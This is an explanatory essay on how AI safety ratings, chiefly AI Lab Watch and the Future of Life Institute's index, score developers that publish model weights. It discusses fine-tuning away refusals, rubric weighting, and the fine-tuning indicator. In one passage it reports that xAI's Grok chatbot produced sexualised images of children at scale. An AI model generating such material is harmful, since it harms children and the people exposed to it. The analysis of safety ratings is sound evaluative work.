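# Should releasing model weights lower an AI developer's safety score?

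## What open-weight release is and how safety ratings work

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine its output for a given input. A safety rating is a published comparison of how AI developers handle the dangers of their systems, usually in grades or points. Rating organisations have to decide how to score a developer that publishes its weights. The developer loses control of some protections against misuse, and outsiders can run, study and change the model without permission.

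### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A developer trains a model by running a huge number of examples through it and adjusting its weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions. They are saved as a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable software has the model.

Most people never handle those files. They use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, and reach it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send it requests. According to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, several things change when the developer also releases the files. Users can alter the model, and the developer can no longer see or control what they do with it. Users can also run it on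 any machine they choose, so a hospital, for example, can keep patient records in the building.

People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The NTIA gives the benign example of teaching a model a language missing from its original training data. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. It can also remove refusals that the developer trained into the model, and whoever does this can share the altered copy. Some changes need no new data. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware, and merging combines several models into one.

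Users of hosted models can do a little of this too. Some developers offer fine-tuning through their API, and some prompts can "jailbreak" a hosted model into giving an answer its developer meant to block. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that whoever runs an API can monitor requests, limit their rate, and block a user at any moment. A copy on someone's own hardware is hard or impossible to monitor.

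Safeguards against misuse are therefore either trained into the model or run on the developer's servers. The trained safeguards are mainly refusals of certain requests, while those on the servers are input and output filters, monitoring and account bans. Only the trained safeguards come with downloaded weights. The French developer Mistral warned of this when it published the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, teams that host the model themselves have to supply their own protections because the download doesn't include those on Mistral's API. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over prompts from three test sets, but this figure doesn't show how the model behaves after someone has fine-tuned it.

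A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then published the model's weights. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released version solves 81% of the problems in a test called xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Those results suggest that the restriction reduced the model's skill modestly.

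Downloading a model's weights doesn't give someone the hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that the largest Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even at reduced precision. The processors alone would cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. Larger models can now run on smaller equipment. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion weights running on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough if every weight takes up a byte or less. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights and would need more than three times as much memory, so most users will have to rent machines to run it. The NTIA points out that large models tend to run in commercial data centres,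 so a model's size affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work.

### Why "open-weight" is less than "open source"

In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's code. An AI model involves training data, training code and the weights that training produces. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and freely modify, whatever else the developer withholds. They avoid "open source" because many supposedly open releases lack the data or the full code, and outsiders need both to rebuild the model from scratch.

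Most of the best-known releases fall short in this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source AI. Mozilla also mentions a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published weights, data and training code together. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls the ordinary kind of release "open distribution". People can run such a model on their own machines, but they cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does.

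Licences further limit openness on paper. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that offers K3.1 Pro to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, and Meta attaches "limited commercial terms" to Muse Spark Open. But a licence may do little to restrain someone who means harm. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. For a safety rating, then, the availability of the files probably matters more than the licence terms.

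### Which developers publish their weights

A developer's flagship is the most capable model it offers at the time of rating. As of early December 2026, the leading US developers do not release the weights of their flagships. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which are available only through an API. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is also API-only, so not every Chinese developer releases the weights of all its models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, posted the weights of its flagship in early November on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Z.ai and DeepSeek, also Chinese, release the weights of strong models too. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that Mistral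 released the weights of Large 4, which it calls its flagship, on 29 October.

Moonshot and Mistral both hosted their models for at most a few weeks before releasing the weights. The NTIA describes staged release as a way to reveal risks before access widens, but Mistral used the interval for further training.

Meta has changed course twice on releasing weights. It published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched their successor, Muse Spark, only as a hosted model. It then released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and of a version of Muse Spark on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By then Meta had stronger models, called Muse Wonder, which remain available only on its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

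These releases matter for ratings because the models are now close to the hosted ones in capability. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Mozilla gives Epoch's more recent figure as about four months. That figure is an average, and the gap still varies widely by task. Amazon (2026) included a table of test results when it released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. In that table, K3.1 Pro beats every closed model on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark (77.9 against 75.2 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2), but reaches only about half of Fable's score on a set of scientific tasks (35.7 against 70.2). Amazon ran those tests itself and was advertising a rival product.

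### How a safety rating is built

A rating starts from a rubric, which has criteria, a scale for marking each one, and a rule for combining the marks. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, is a well-known example. A criterion, or indicator, might be whether the developer tests its models before launch for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

The rater then gathers evidence, much of it from the developers' own safety frameworks (published policies on how a developer will assess and manage severe risks), reports on particular models, and answers to questionnaires. Outside tests and press coverage can supply more. The material is uneven. Özcan and colleagues report that a 2024 assessment by their own institution, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found robust protocols at some companies and no structured safety framework at others.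 Where a developer has published nothing on a point, the rater has to enter either a zero or a blank. A zero treats silence as proof that the developer does nothing, while a blank drops the criterion, so the developer isn't penalized for its secrecy.

Graders turn the evidence into marks, and arithmetic turns the marks into a score. Take an invented rubric with three criteria and the usual American grade points (A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1, F = 0). A developer gets a B for risk assessment, a D for safeguards and an A for disclosure. If the criteria count for 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the score is

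0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4,

which is a little better than a C. If disclosure counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 each, the same marks come to 3.2, a B. Nothing about the developer has changed. Equal shares are no escape from the problem, since they too express a view about what matters (here they would give 2.67).

Averaging also lets a high grade on one criterion offset a low grade on another, as the A for disclosure offsets the D on safeguards here. A rater who thinks some failings are too serious to offset can set a cap, so that a very low mark on one criterion limits the whole score. If several experts grade the same developer, their average can also hide disagreement. An A and an F average to 2.0, the same as two Cs. Open weights could easily cause such disagreement.

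### Practices, risk and disclosure

This arithmetic doesn't settle what the score measures. It might measure the quality of a developer's practices, including whether it tests its models, acts on the results and takes advice from people who can say no. It might measure the risk that the models pose, which depends on what they can do and who can get hold of them. Or it might measure how much the developer tells the public about those practices and risks.

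Suppose a small developer trains a model far weaker than dozens that anyone can already download. It tests the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities, finds none, and has an outside expert check the work. It then publishes the weights but keeps the test reports private because of a contract with the testing firm. This developer has good practices but poor disclosure. The risk from its model is low, but mostly because the model is weak, and it would have been about as low without any testing. If the same people applied the same care to one of the strongest models in the world, their practices would earn the same score, but the risk might be far higher.

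How a grader should treat published weights depends on whether the score measures practices, risk, or disclosure. A score for practices depends on how the developer reached its decision, and a download link is little evidence of that. Releasing a weak model should barely lower a risk score, while releasing a very capable one might lower it a great deal. Publishing weights is hardly a reason to lower a disclosure score, but it doesn't make up for missing test reports either.

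Meta's record shows how grades for safety practices and disclosure can differ. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced models with open weights and published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. For Muse Spark Open, Meta says that it added safety training with open release in mind, evaluated the model under its framework and found that it met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model's documentation and promised a full evaluation report. A grader of practices might give credit immediately, based on Meta's account. A grader of disclosure would have reason to withhold some marks until the full report appeared. Neither mark would measure how much harm the model could do if misused, and readers couldn't tell from an overall grade whether practices, disclosure or potential harm had raised or lowered it.

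Rating organisations have to decide whether a developer that publishes a model's weights should score lower than it would have if it had kept the same model hosted. They can deduct points for every weight release, regardless of the model's capabilities. They can deduct points only when the model exceeds some level of dangerous capability. Or they can deduct nothing for the release and judge the developer's testing and decision-making by the same criteria as for any other launch. The comparison has to hold the model and the developer's care constant, because developers that publish weights may also differ from others in how much they test and report, and those differences alone can lower a score.

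## How a rubric can lower an open-weight developer's score

A rubric can lower an open-weight developer's score directly, with a criterion that counts the release against the developer, or indirectly, with a criterion that requires something only a hosted model can have. The second kind of criterion may not mention weights at all.

The most direct penalty would be a yes-or-no criterion that gives a mark to a developer only if it keeps its flagship model's weights private. A milder criterion would also give the mark to a developer that publishes weights but has said which test results would make it stop publishing them. A rater could also apply the penalty under safeguards, by giving no marks for refusals trained into a model once its weights are public.

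Indirect penalties usually come from criteria about users and security. One criterion might require the developer to check customers' identities before giving them access, a practice known by the banking term "know your customer" (KYC). Another might require it to ban people who break its terms. But someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face may never deal with the developer and has no account the developer could close. A criterion on protecting weights from theft also penalizes the developer for the published model, because its weights are already public. The developer can still earn part of the credit by protecting its unreleased models.

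A rater can find these penalties by imagining a developer that does everything well but publishes its weights, then checking which points it cannot earn. Readers of the finished rating will find them much harder to spot. For example, a hypothetical rubric might give 20 of its 100 points to deployment, with 4 each for a written rule on when to release weights, identity checks, monitoring, account bans and output filters. An open-weight developer with an excellent release rule gets 4 points, while a hosted developer that takes equal care with an equally capable model gets 20. The open-weight developer loses 16 points because it released its weights, even though it met the only criterion that mentions them. It also gets the same score as a hosted developer that wrote a good release rule but has none of the other four safeguards.

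A 16-point deduction for publishing weights may go unchallenged when it is spread over four criteria that each look sensible. Even the person who wrote the criteria may not have noticed it. If the rater had announced it as a single deduction, people would have asked why it was 16 points.

A rubric can easily lower an open-weight developer's score because much of the practice that raters draw on was developed for hosted models. METR, a US research group, compared developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It found that, for models with more dangerous abilities, every framework promised both security to prevent theft of the weights and safeguards on deployment. A rater who turns those promises into a checklist also adopts the assumption that the weights are secret. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez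 and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. But they also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one followed all four of the practices they recommend for such models, while most followed none. A rubric designed for open weights might therefore have given many of these developers low marks too.

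An unintended penalty can still be fair. A developer that can't ban a user has lost a real protection. A score of zero may be accurate if the model could help someone build a weapon, but it gives almost no information about the risk from a weak model.

### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

This problem arose soon after an early safety scorecard, AI Lab Watch, launched on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as his own project, without funding or institutional backing. He listed actions that leading developers could take to make AI safer and scored several companies on them. One category, "deployment", covered how a company makes its models available.

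Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, criticized the "deployment" category in an online comment. He had expected it to cover things like output filters, but it seemed to penalize companies for open-sourcing their models. He found that odd because open-sourcing was "not clearly bad right now". He also disputed the site's claim that Meta released all its weights. He pointed out that Meta had held back many image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was weighing risks and benefits. He wanted a clearer label if the category was mainly a penalty for open-sourcing, though he also thought the penalty was undeserved.

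Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong, but on a closer look agreed with him and called the problem a bug. Companies could meet the category's first criterion by offering their most powerful models through an API or something similar, or at least by having a specific risk-assessment result that would make them stop releasing weights. A company with a good rule of this kind could therefore release weights and still meet it. But later criteria required particular countermeasures, including enforcement and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which no company can consistently impose on people who hold the weights. The commenter added that such measures weren't justified for the models of the time, which posed little risk, yet the criteria seemed to require companies to have them in place already.

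The reviewer wanted to make the whole category conditional, so that a company would get the marks if it had a credible plan to adopt these measures once its models were powerful enough to need them. The reviewer thought releasing a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B was probably good at the time, provided the release was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and didn't leak secrets about the model's architecture.

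Stein-Perlman agreed that the reviewer had found a flaw. He had put little effort into the point because he didn't think it would change any company's score. He also noticed that his site said some criteria required companies to keep their weights private, which contradicted the principle he was now accepting.

He was plausibly right about the scores. A company would gain from the change only if it published weights and had a credible plan to stop. Meta was the obvious candidate, but the evidence Hendrycks offered was a remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had said, without giving a threshold, that Meta would decide whether to open-source a model after looking at what it and others were observing and what it could mitigate.

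### Credit for being prepared

Stein-Perlman proposed rewording the individual criteria. The criterion "use KYC", for example, would also credit a company that says or shows it is prepared to introduce KYC at some threshold of capability or risk, provided the threshold isn't too high.

Suppose a small developer publishes the weights of a weak model. Its written policy is to switch to hosted access with know-your-customer (KYC) checks once a model scores above a set level on a test of skills useful for biological weapons. Under the old wording, the developer got no credit for KYC. Under the new wording, it gets credit, as does a hosted company that already checks its customers. If the developer later publishes the weights of a model that scores above the set level, it loses that credit because it has passed its own threshold without KYC. The new wording therefore limits the indirect penalty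 to dangerous releases.

An open-weight developer, though, can't add identity checks to weights it has already released, so being "prepared to introduce KYC" can only mean promising to host its next model instead of publishing the weights. The same promise would also satisfy reworded criteria on account bans, monitoring and output filters, and probably the criterion on release rules. In the invented rubric above, one sentence in a policy document could earn all 20 points. A rater could avoid this by scoring the promise once, then marking the other criteria on evidence that the developer can run such measures.

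The reviewer also found it "thorny" that a company might get points just by saying it would do something, and absolutely ruled this out for security. The reviewer wanted a company to have to show that its weights are secure now, because there seemed to be no fully convincing way to show that it could secure them. A server that withstood attacks by well-funded professional hackers would be some evidence, but would cover only part of what security involves. Stein-Perlman suggested a stricter wording, under which a company would have to adopt the measure or else demonstrate that it could and have a good plan to do so. He thought even this could be unfair, because a company might reasonably not have got that far yet, especially if its models were well behind the leaders', and because some abilities are hard to demonstrate even for a company that has them.

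Hendrycks also thought the scorecard's "training" category gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break and nobody should trust. Changing the deployment category to meet his objection there could make this problem worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later gave his distrust some support, reporting that even the companies that lead on safety practices are retreating from their earlier commitments.

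A grader could assess separately whether a developer can adopt a measure and whether it will. Ability is fairly easy to check for KYC or monitoring. Mistral and Moonshot host the models whose weights they publish, so a grader can look at what they already do on their own servers. Willingness is harder to judge, because the developer has to give up a release it may badly want to make. The best evidence is probably a model it has held back, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder, although Meta may have commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

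The grader also has to decide when a threshold is "too high". In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to reduce the risk before an external release if a model gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. One grader could accept that as a threshold, while another could object that "significant" leaves Meta free to decide each case. Anyone can check whether a company uses know-your-customer (KYC) screening today, but graders have to judge whether it is prepared to do so at a reasonable threshold, and two careful graders could give different marks.

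Stein-Perlman wrote that capturing every nuance can make a scorecard less simple and legible, though he admitted that his own criteria could still be made more nuanced and also simpler and more legible. The reviewer suspected that a scorecard of this kind would always be somewhat arbitrary in requiring specific countermeasures. The discussion also raised an extreme case, in which a company releases a risky model because it believes that alarming or informing the public will do more good than the release does harm. A perfectly responsible company could conceivably do this, so perhaps it should get full points. But a rubric that allowed for this case would have to grade companies on their stated motives, even though any company can claim good ones.

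Simple criteria can also go wrong. In another discussion of the launch, Hendrycks argued that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but found it hard to capture in objective criteria based on public information, so his scorecard couldn't give Google credit for this apparent strength.

### The rebuilt scorecard

Stein-Perlman announced a new scorecard on 26 May 2025. He had redone the content from scratch (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, 2025), and the new version had no "deployment" category. By July, the AI Lab Watch (2025) site had scores for seven companies in seven categories. The table shows the scores of four of these companies. Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of their leading models at the time, while Anthropic and xAI hosted theirs.

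| Category | Weight | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 0% | 28% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
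| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

None of the seven category descriptions counts publishing weights against a company. The closest is misuse prevention, under which companies should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse "for deployments via API" once their models can enable catastrophic harm. This wording applies the idea behind the 2024 repair to the whole category, since it gives credit for preparation and ties the need for safeguards to what the model can do. The phrase "via API" leaves it unclear whether a company with no hosted model would be exempt or would fail. The marks don't settle this, since xAI got 0% as well as Meta and DeepSeek.

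Misuse prevention and security together make up 24% of the total, so a developer that could earn nothing in either would have a ceiling of 76%. In practice the loss was tiny, because nobody did well in those categories. Anthropic's marks there brought it only

0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.8 percentage points.

If Meta had received the same two marks, it would have scored about 6% instead of 5%. Most of the gap between the two companies came from other categories. In risk assessment alone, Anthropic earned almost 12 points and Meta about 0.3, and a developer can assess a model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights.

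Exempting open-weight developers from both categories would have created the opposite problem, because a developer could have raised its score by releasing its weights. Anthropic did worse in those two categories than in most of the others. If it had published its weights and a grader had therefore dropped both categories from its average, its score would have risen from 27% to about 34%, even though it would have given up its control over misuse.

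A release might also have earned credit in the scorecard's safety research category, where companies scored points for giving outside researchers deep access to their models. But DeepSeek got only 8% there, so publishing its weights added at most about one point to its total.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the marks and weightings were largely judgment calls. When a commenter asked why he showed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing.

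By August 2025, Stein-Perlman had a stronger reason to treat some releases differently. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. He argued that a company with such a model must stop extremists from misusing it through the API and keep them from getting the weights. A company that published the weights would fail the second requirement, so his reasoning would justify a direct penalty. The argument doesn't extend to models without dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, when the highest mark for misuse prevention was 14%, and said he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

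## How published ratings treat open-weight release

Unlike the rebuilt AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a criterion on publishing weights. Seven outside experts grade the companies, and the facts they consider include whether anyone can download a company's best model and remove its safeguards.

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gather facts on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. The experts read these facts and give each company one letter grade per domain. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters, and they don't publish marks for individual indicators. The institute converts the letters to US grade points, averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

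### The indicator that counts release against a company

The indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", in the domain "Current Harms", measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's built-in safety measures by fine-tuning it. It distinguishes fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where the main safety filters stay on, from a full release of weights, where users may disable every protection unless the company has added tamper-resistant controls. The institute says it included the indicator because malicious actors could use released weights to create "uncensored or harmful versions". It argues that hosted fine-tuning keeps the guardrails while allowing "responsible customization".

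If a company has published nothing about fine-tuning or its weights, the institute assumes the public has no access, which favours the company. This assumption seems reasonable, since a public release of weights is hard to miss.

The table shows what the institute recorded about each company's weights, along with the company's grade for Current Harms and its overall score.

| Company | Flagship | Flagship's weights | Other weights released | Current Harms | Overall |
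|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Protected | None listed | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Protected | gpt-oss models | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Protected | Gemma models | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Protected | Llama models | D- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Released | None listed | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Protected | Other Qwen models | C- | 0.87 |
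| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Protected | Grok 1 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Released | None listed | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Released | None listed | F | 0.33 |

The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also mention hosted fine-tuning, mostly of older or smaller models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users.

The Future of Life Institute adds that none of the three companies that released the weights of their flagship models has tamper-resistant safeguards. It wrote the same about every released flagship in its Summer 2025 and Winter 2025 editions, which both listed Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) as having released theirs. A company could in principle release its flagship and still get a good entry by making the safeguards tamper-resistant, but none did so in these three editions, so releasing the flagship has always produced an unfavourable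 entry.

The indicator fits awkwardly in the Current Harms domain, which the institute says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". But the entries on fine-tuning record only that the weights are public and lack special protection. They include no test of how easily someone could remove a model's refusals, and no case in which someone did so and caused harm. They describe how harm could happen, so the indicator would fit better in a domain about risk.

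The indicator also compares a company's released models with its other models, so "frontier" seems to mean the best model that company offers. Mistral Large 3 gets the same unfavourable entry as any other released flagship, however capable it is. A company with a stronger hosted flagship could release a model better than Large 3, and the institute would still describe its frontier weights as protected. Yet the danger from a released model depends on what people can do with it, which doesn't change when its developer builds something better. The institute lists the other released models, so an expert can take them into account, but the indicator's definition doesn't require comparing their capabilities.

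The wording of these secondary entries has also become inconsistent. In Winter 2025, the institute wrote that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma had no tamper-resistant safeguards. In Summer 2026, it dropped that remark for both families but kept it for the older or smaller models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba. An expert reading only the newer entries might think that OpenAI and Google had since added such safeguards.

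### Credit for the same release elsewhere

Under two other indicators, the same companies get favourable entries for publishing weights. "Supporting External Safety Research", in the Existential Safety domain, covers mentoring, funding and "deep model access", which means access beyond a public API, such as permission to fine-tune a company's best models or study versions without safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI give such access only to a few testing partners. Anyone who downloads weights already has much of it, and the Future of Life Institute writes that releases by Z.ai and Mistral provide "de facto deep access". It also notes that DeepSeek helps outside researchers by publishing intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

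Alibaba gets the same credit, even though its flagship is hosted, because many people use its other Qwen models. The institute doesn't mention gpt-oss, Gemma or Llama under this indicator, although researchers can download those too. OpenAI, Google and Meta may therefore have missed credit that Alibaba received for similar releases.

The second favourable entry comes under "User Privacy", in Current Harms, where the institute asks whether customers can run a company's frontier model on their own machines. DeepSeek and Z.ai get a "Yes". Anthropic gets a "No", while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba get a "No" with a note that they have released less powerful models.

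Meta's entry in the privacy row appears to be "Yes", which contradicts the fine-tuning table, where the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark, are "protected". Muse Spark was available only as a hosted model at the time of the index. The privacy row also has eight answers for nine companies, and Mistral's seems to be missing. Both problems would make sense if the institute had copied the row from its Winter 2025 edition, which did not rate Mistral and treated Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, as Meta's flagship. If so, the experts saw an incorrect credit for Meta and no credit for Mistral, which had released its weights.

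### What the indicator could cost

The Current Harms domain has nine indicators. If an expert weighted them equally, raising the fine-tuning mark from an F to an A would add 4.0 ÷ 9, or 0.44, to the domain grade. The overall score averages six domains, so it would rise by 0.44 ÷ 6, or about 0.07. Mistral would go from 0.33 to 0.40 and still be last, behind DeepSeek at 0.47. If only DeepSeek gained the 0.07, it would have 0.54 and still trail xAI.

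The entries that favour release could offset the loss under fine-tuning. Deep access is one of three parts of an indicator, in a domain with four indicators. With equal weights throughout, moving from an F to an A for deep access would add 4.0 ÷ (3 × 4 × 6), or about 0.06, to the overall score. Private hosting is one of two parts of the privacy indicator, so it could add about 0.04. Together they come to 0.09, slightly more than the 0.07 that could be lost under fine-tuning. On these assumptions, a company that released its flagship model's weights would gain a little overall.

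The experts didn't have to use equal weights, however, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody outside the process can calculate how much releasing a flagship model lowered a developer's grade. An expert who considers such a release reckless could have based most of the grade on it, while another could have ignored it.

The fine-tuning indicator could have lowered a developer's overall score by at most 0.67. That is the difference between an F and an A in Current Harms (4.0 ÷ 6), and it assumes every expert based the whole grade on fine-tuning. With that increase, Mistral would have scored 1.00, a D. To lift Mistral just out of the F range, to 0.70, the indicator would have had to make up more than half of the Current Harms grade, which seems unlikely because the domain also includes four safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military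 use.

The institute's summary of the experts' comments suggests that they gave it much less. On Current Harms, the summary discusses benchmark results, deaths and other serious harms linked to chatbots, sexualised images of children, and military contracts, but not released weights. The institute recommends that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral publish safety frameworks and explain how they govern themselves, but not that they stop releasing the weights of their flagship models. The summary is selective, so some experts may have marked the companies down for releasing weights without being quoted, but the recommendations would probably mention the practice if it were a major reason for a low grade.

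### Comparing open-weight and hosted developers

The three companies with released flagships average 0.56 overall, while the six with hosted flagships average 1.63. That gap of 1.07 is more than fourteen times the effect calculated above with equal weighting. Most of it must have other causes, unless the experts treated release far more harshly than their comments suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google raise the hosted average considerably. They could have released their flagships' weights and still published detailed safety frameworks, tested their models for dangerous capabilities and produced 114 of the 127 safety research papers that the institute counted.

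Alibaba is a better comparison for the open-weight companies. It hosts its flagship model but, like them, has no published safety framework. Its overall score of 0.87 is almost the same as Z.ai's 0.88, and both got a C- for Current Harms. xAI also hosts its flagship model and has a framework, but it scored only 0.65. It got an F for Current Harms after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of children on a large scale.

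Each company with a released flagship got the same Current Harms grade as one with a hosted flagship: Z.ai matched Alibaba, DeepSeek matched Meta, and Mistral matched xAI. Release may still have lowered their grades. Z.ai, for example, might have earned a higher grade than Alibaba if it had kept GLM-5 hosted. The sheet also appears to credit Alibaba with emergency plans described in survey answers, although Alibaba didn't return the survey. Those answers may belong to Z.ai, which did. But any penalty was small enough for an open-weight developer to match or beat three of the six hosted ones in Current Harms, the domain where the penalty applies.

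Meta is the only company whose flagship changed from open-weight to hosted between editions. Its overall grade rose from a D in Winter 2025 to a D+ in Summer 2026, and its rank from sixth to fourth. Judging by how the institute converts scores to letters, a D covers roughly 1.00 to 1.29, so Meta's score rose by about 0.03 to 0.32 points to reach 1.32. With equal weighting, a better fine-tuning entry would account for 0.07 points, which could be anywhere from less than a quarter of the improvement to all of it.

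Too much else changed to isolate the effect of weight release on Meta's score. Meta had published a new safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, and a report on its tests of Muse Spark for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It had also given outside testers access before the launch. The experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude towards severe risks after it reorganised its leadership. They also had reasons to mark Meta down, including a $375 million jury verdict against it in a child-safety case. For models that reach the "High" risk threshold, the new framework had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The index had also added two indicators to Current Harms and a new member to the panel.

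Meta's rise in the ranking is even weaker evidence, because it partly reflects other companies' falls. Between the two editions, xAI and DeepSeek both dropped from a D to an F, although xAI's flagship model stayed hosted and DeepSeek's stayed open-weight. Grades can therefore move this much without any change in how a company distributes its best model.

If the institute keeps its current approach, it could again record Meta's frontier weights as protected in the next edition, because the version of Muse Spark that Meta has since released isn't its strongest model.

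### Mistral's complaint

Mistral came last in the index and said that the institute's approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The company argued that businesses using its models "decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

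Mistral is right that the index directly penalises releasing weights, and its objection to the stated reason has some merit. The institute describes hosted fine-tuning as a way to customise a model responsibly, but doesn't mention that a business can do the same with downloaded weights. For instance, a bank could fine-tune Large 3 to refuse requests for customers' personal details and run its own filters. Mistral gets no credit on the indicator for making this possible.

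But the bank's controls protect only the bank's version. Someone who wants to use Large 3 for fraud can download another copy and leave out the controls. Responsible customers may not need Mistral's safeguards, for the reason Mistral gives, but the institute is concerned about people who would deliberately remove them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has taken a similar position on responsibility when the customer is a military, saying that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". Organizations that rate developers can hardly accept that view in full, because it would leave them very little to grade after a model's release.

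Mistral's low score has several other explanations. Five of its six domain grades are Fs, and the sixth, for information sharing, is a D-. Without Current Harms, its average would be at most about 0.40, still an F. For Large 3, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or manipulation. It also found no safety research papers and no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders for reporting ways around the model's safeguards. Mistral could have done all of this and still published the weights.

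It also had no published safety framework, although it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which call on companies to develop one. It didn't answer the institute's survey, where it could have described its testing before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI didn't answer either, so the lack of response wasn't unique to open-weight companies, and Z.ai did respond.

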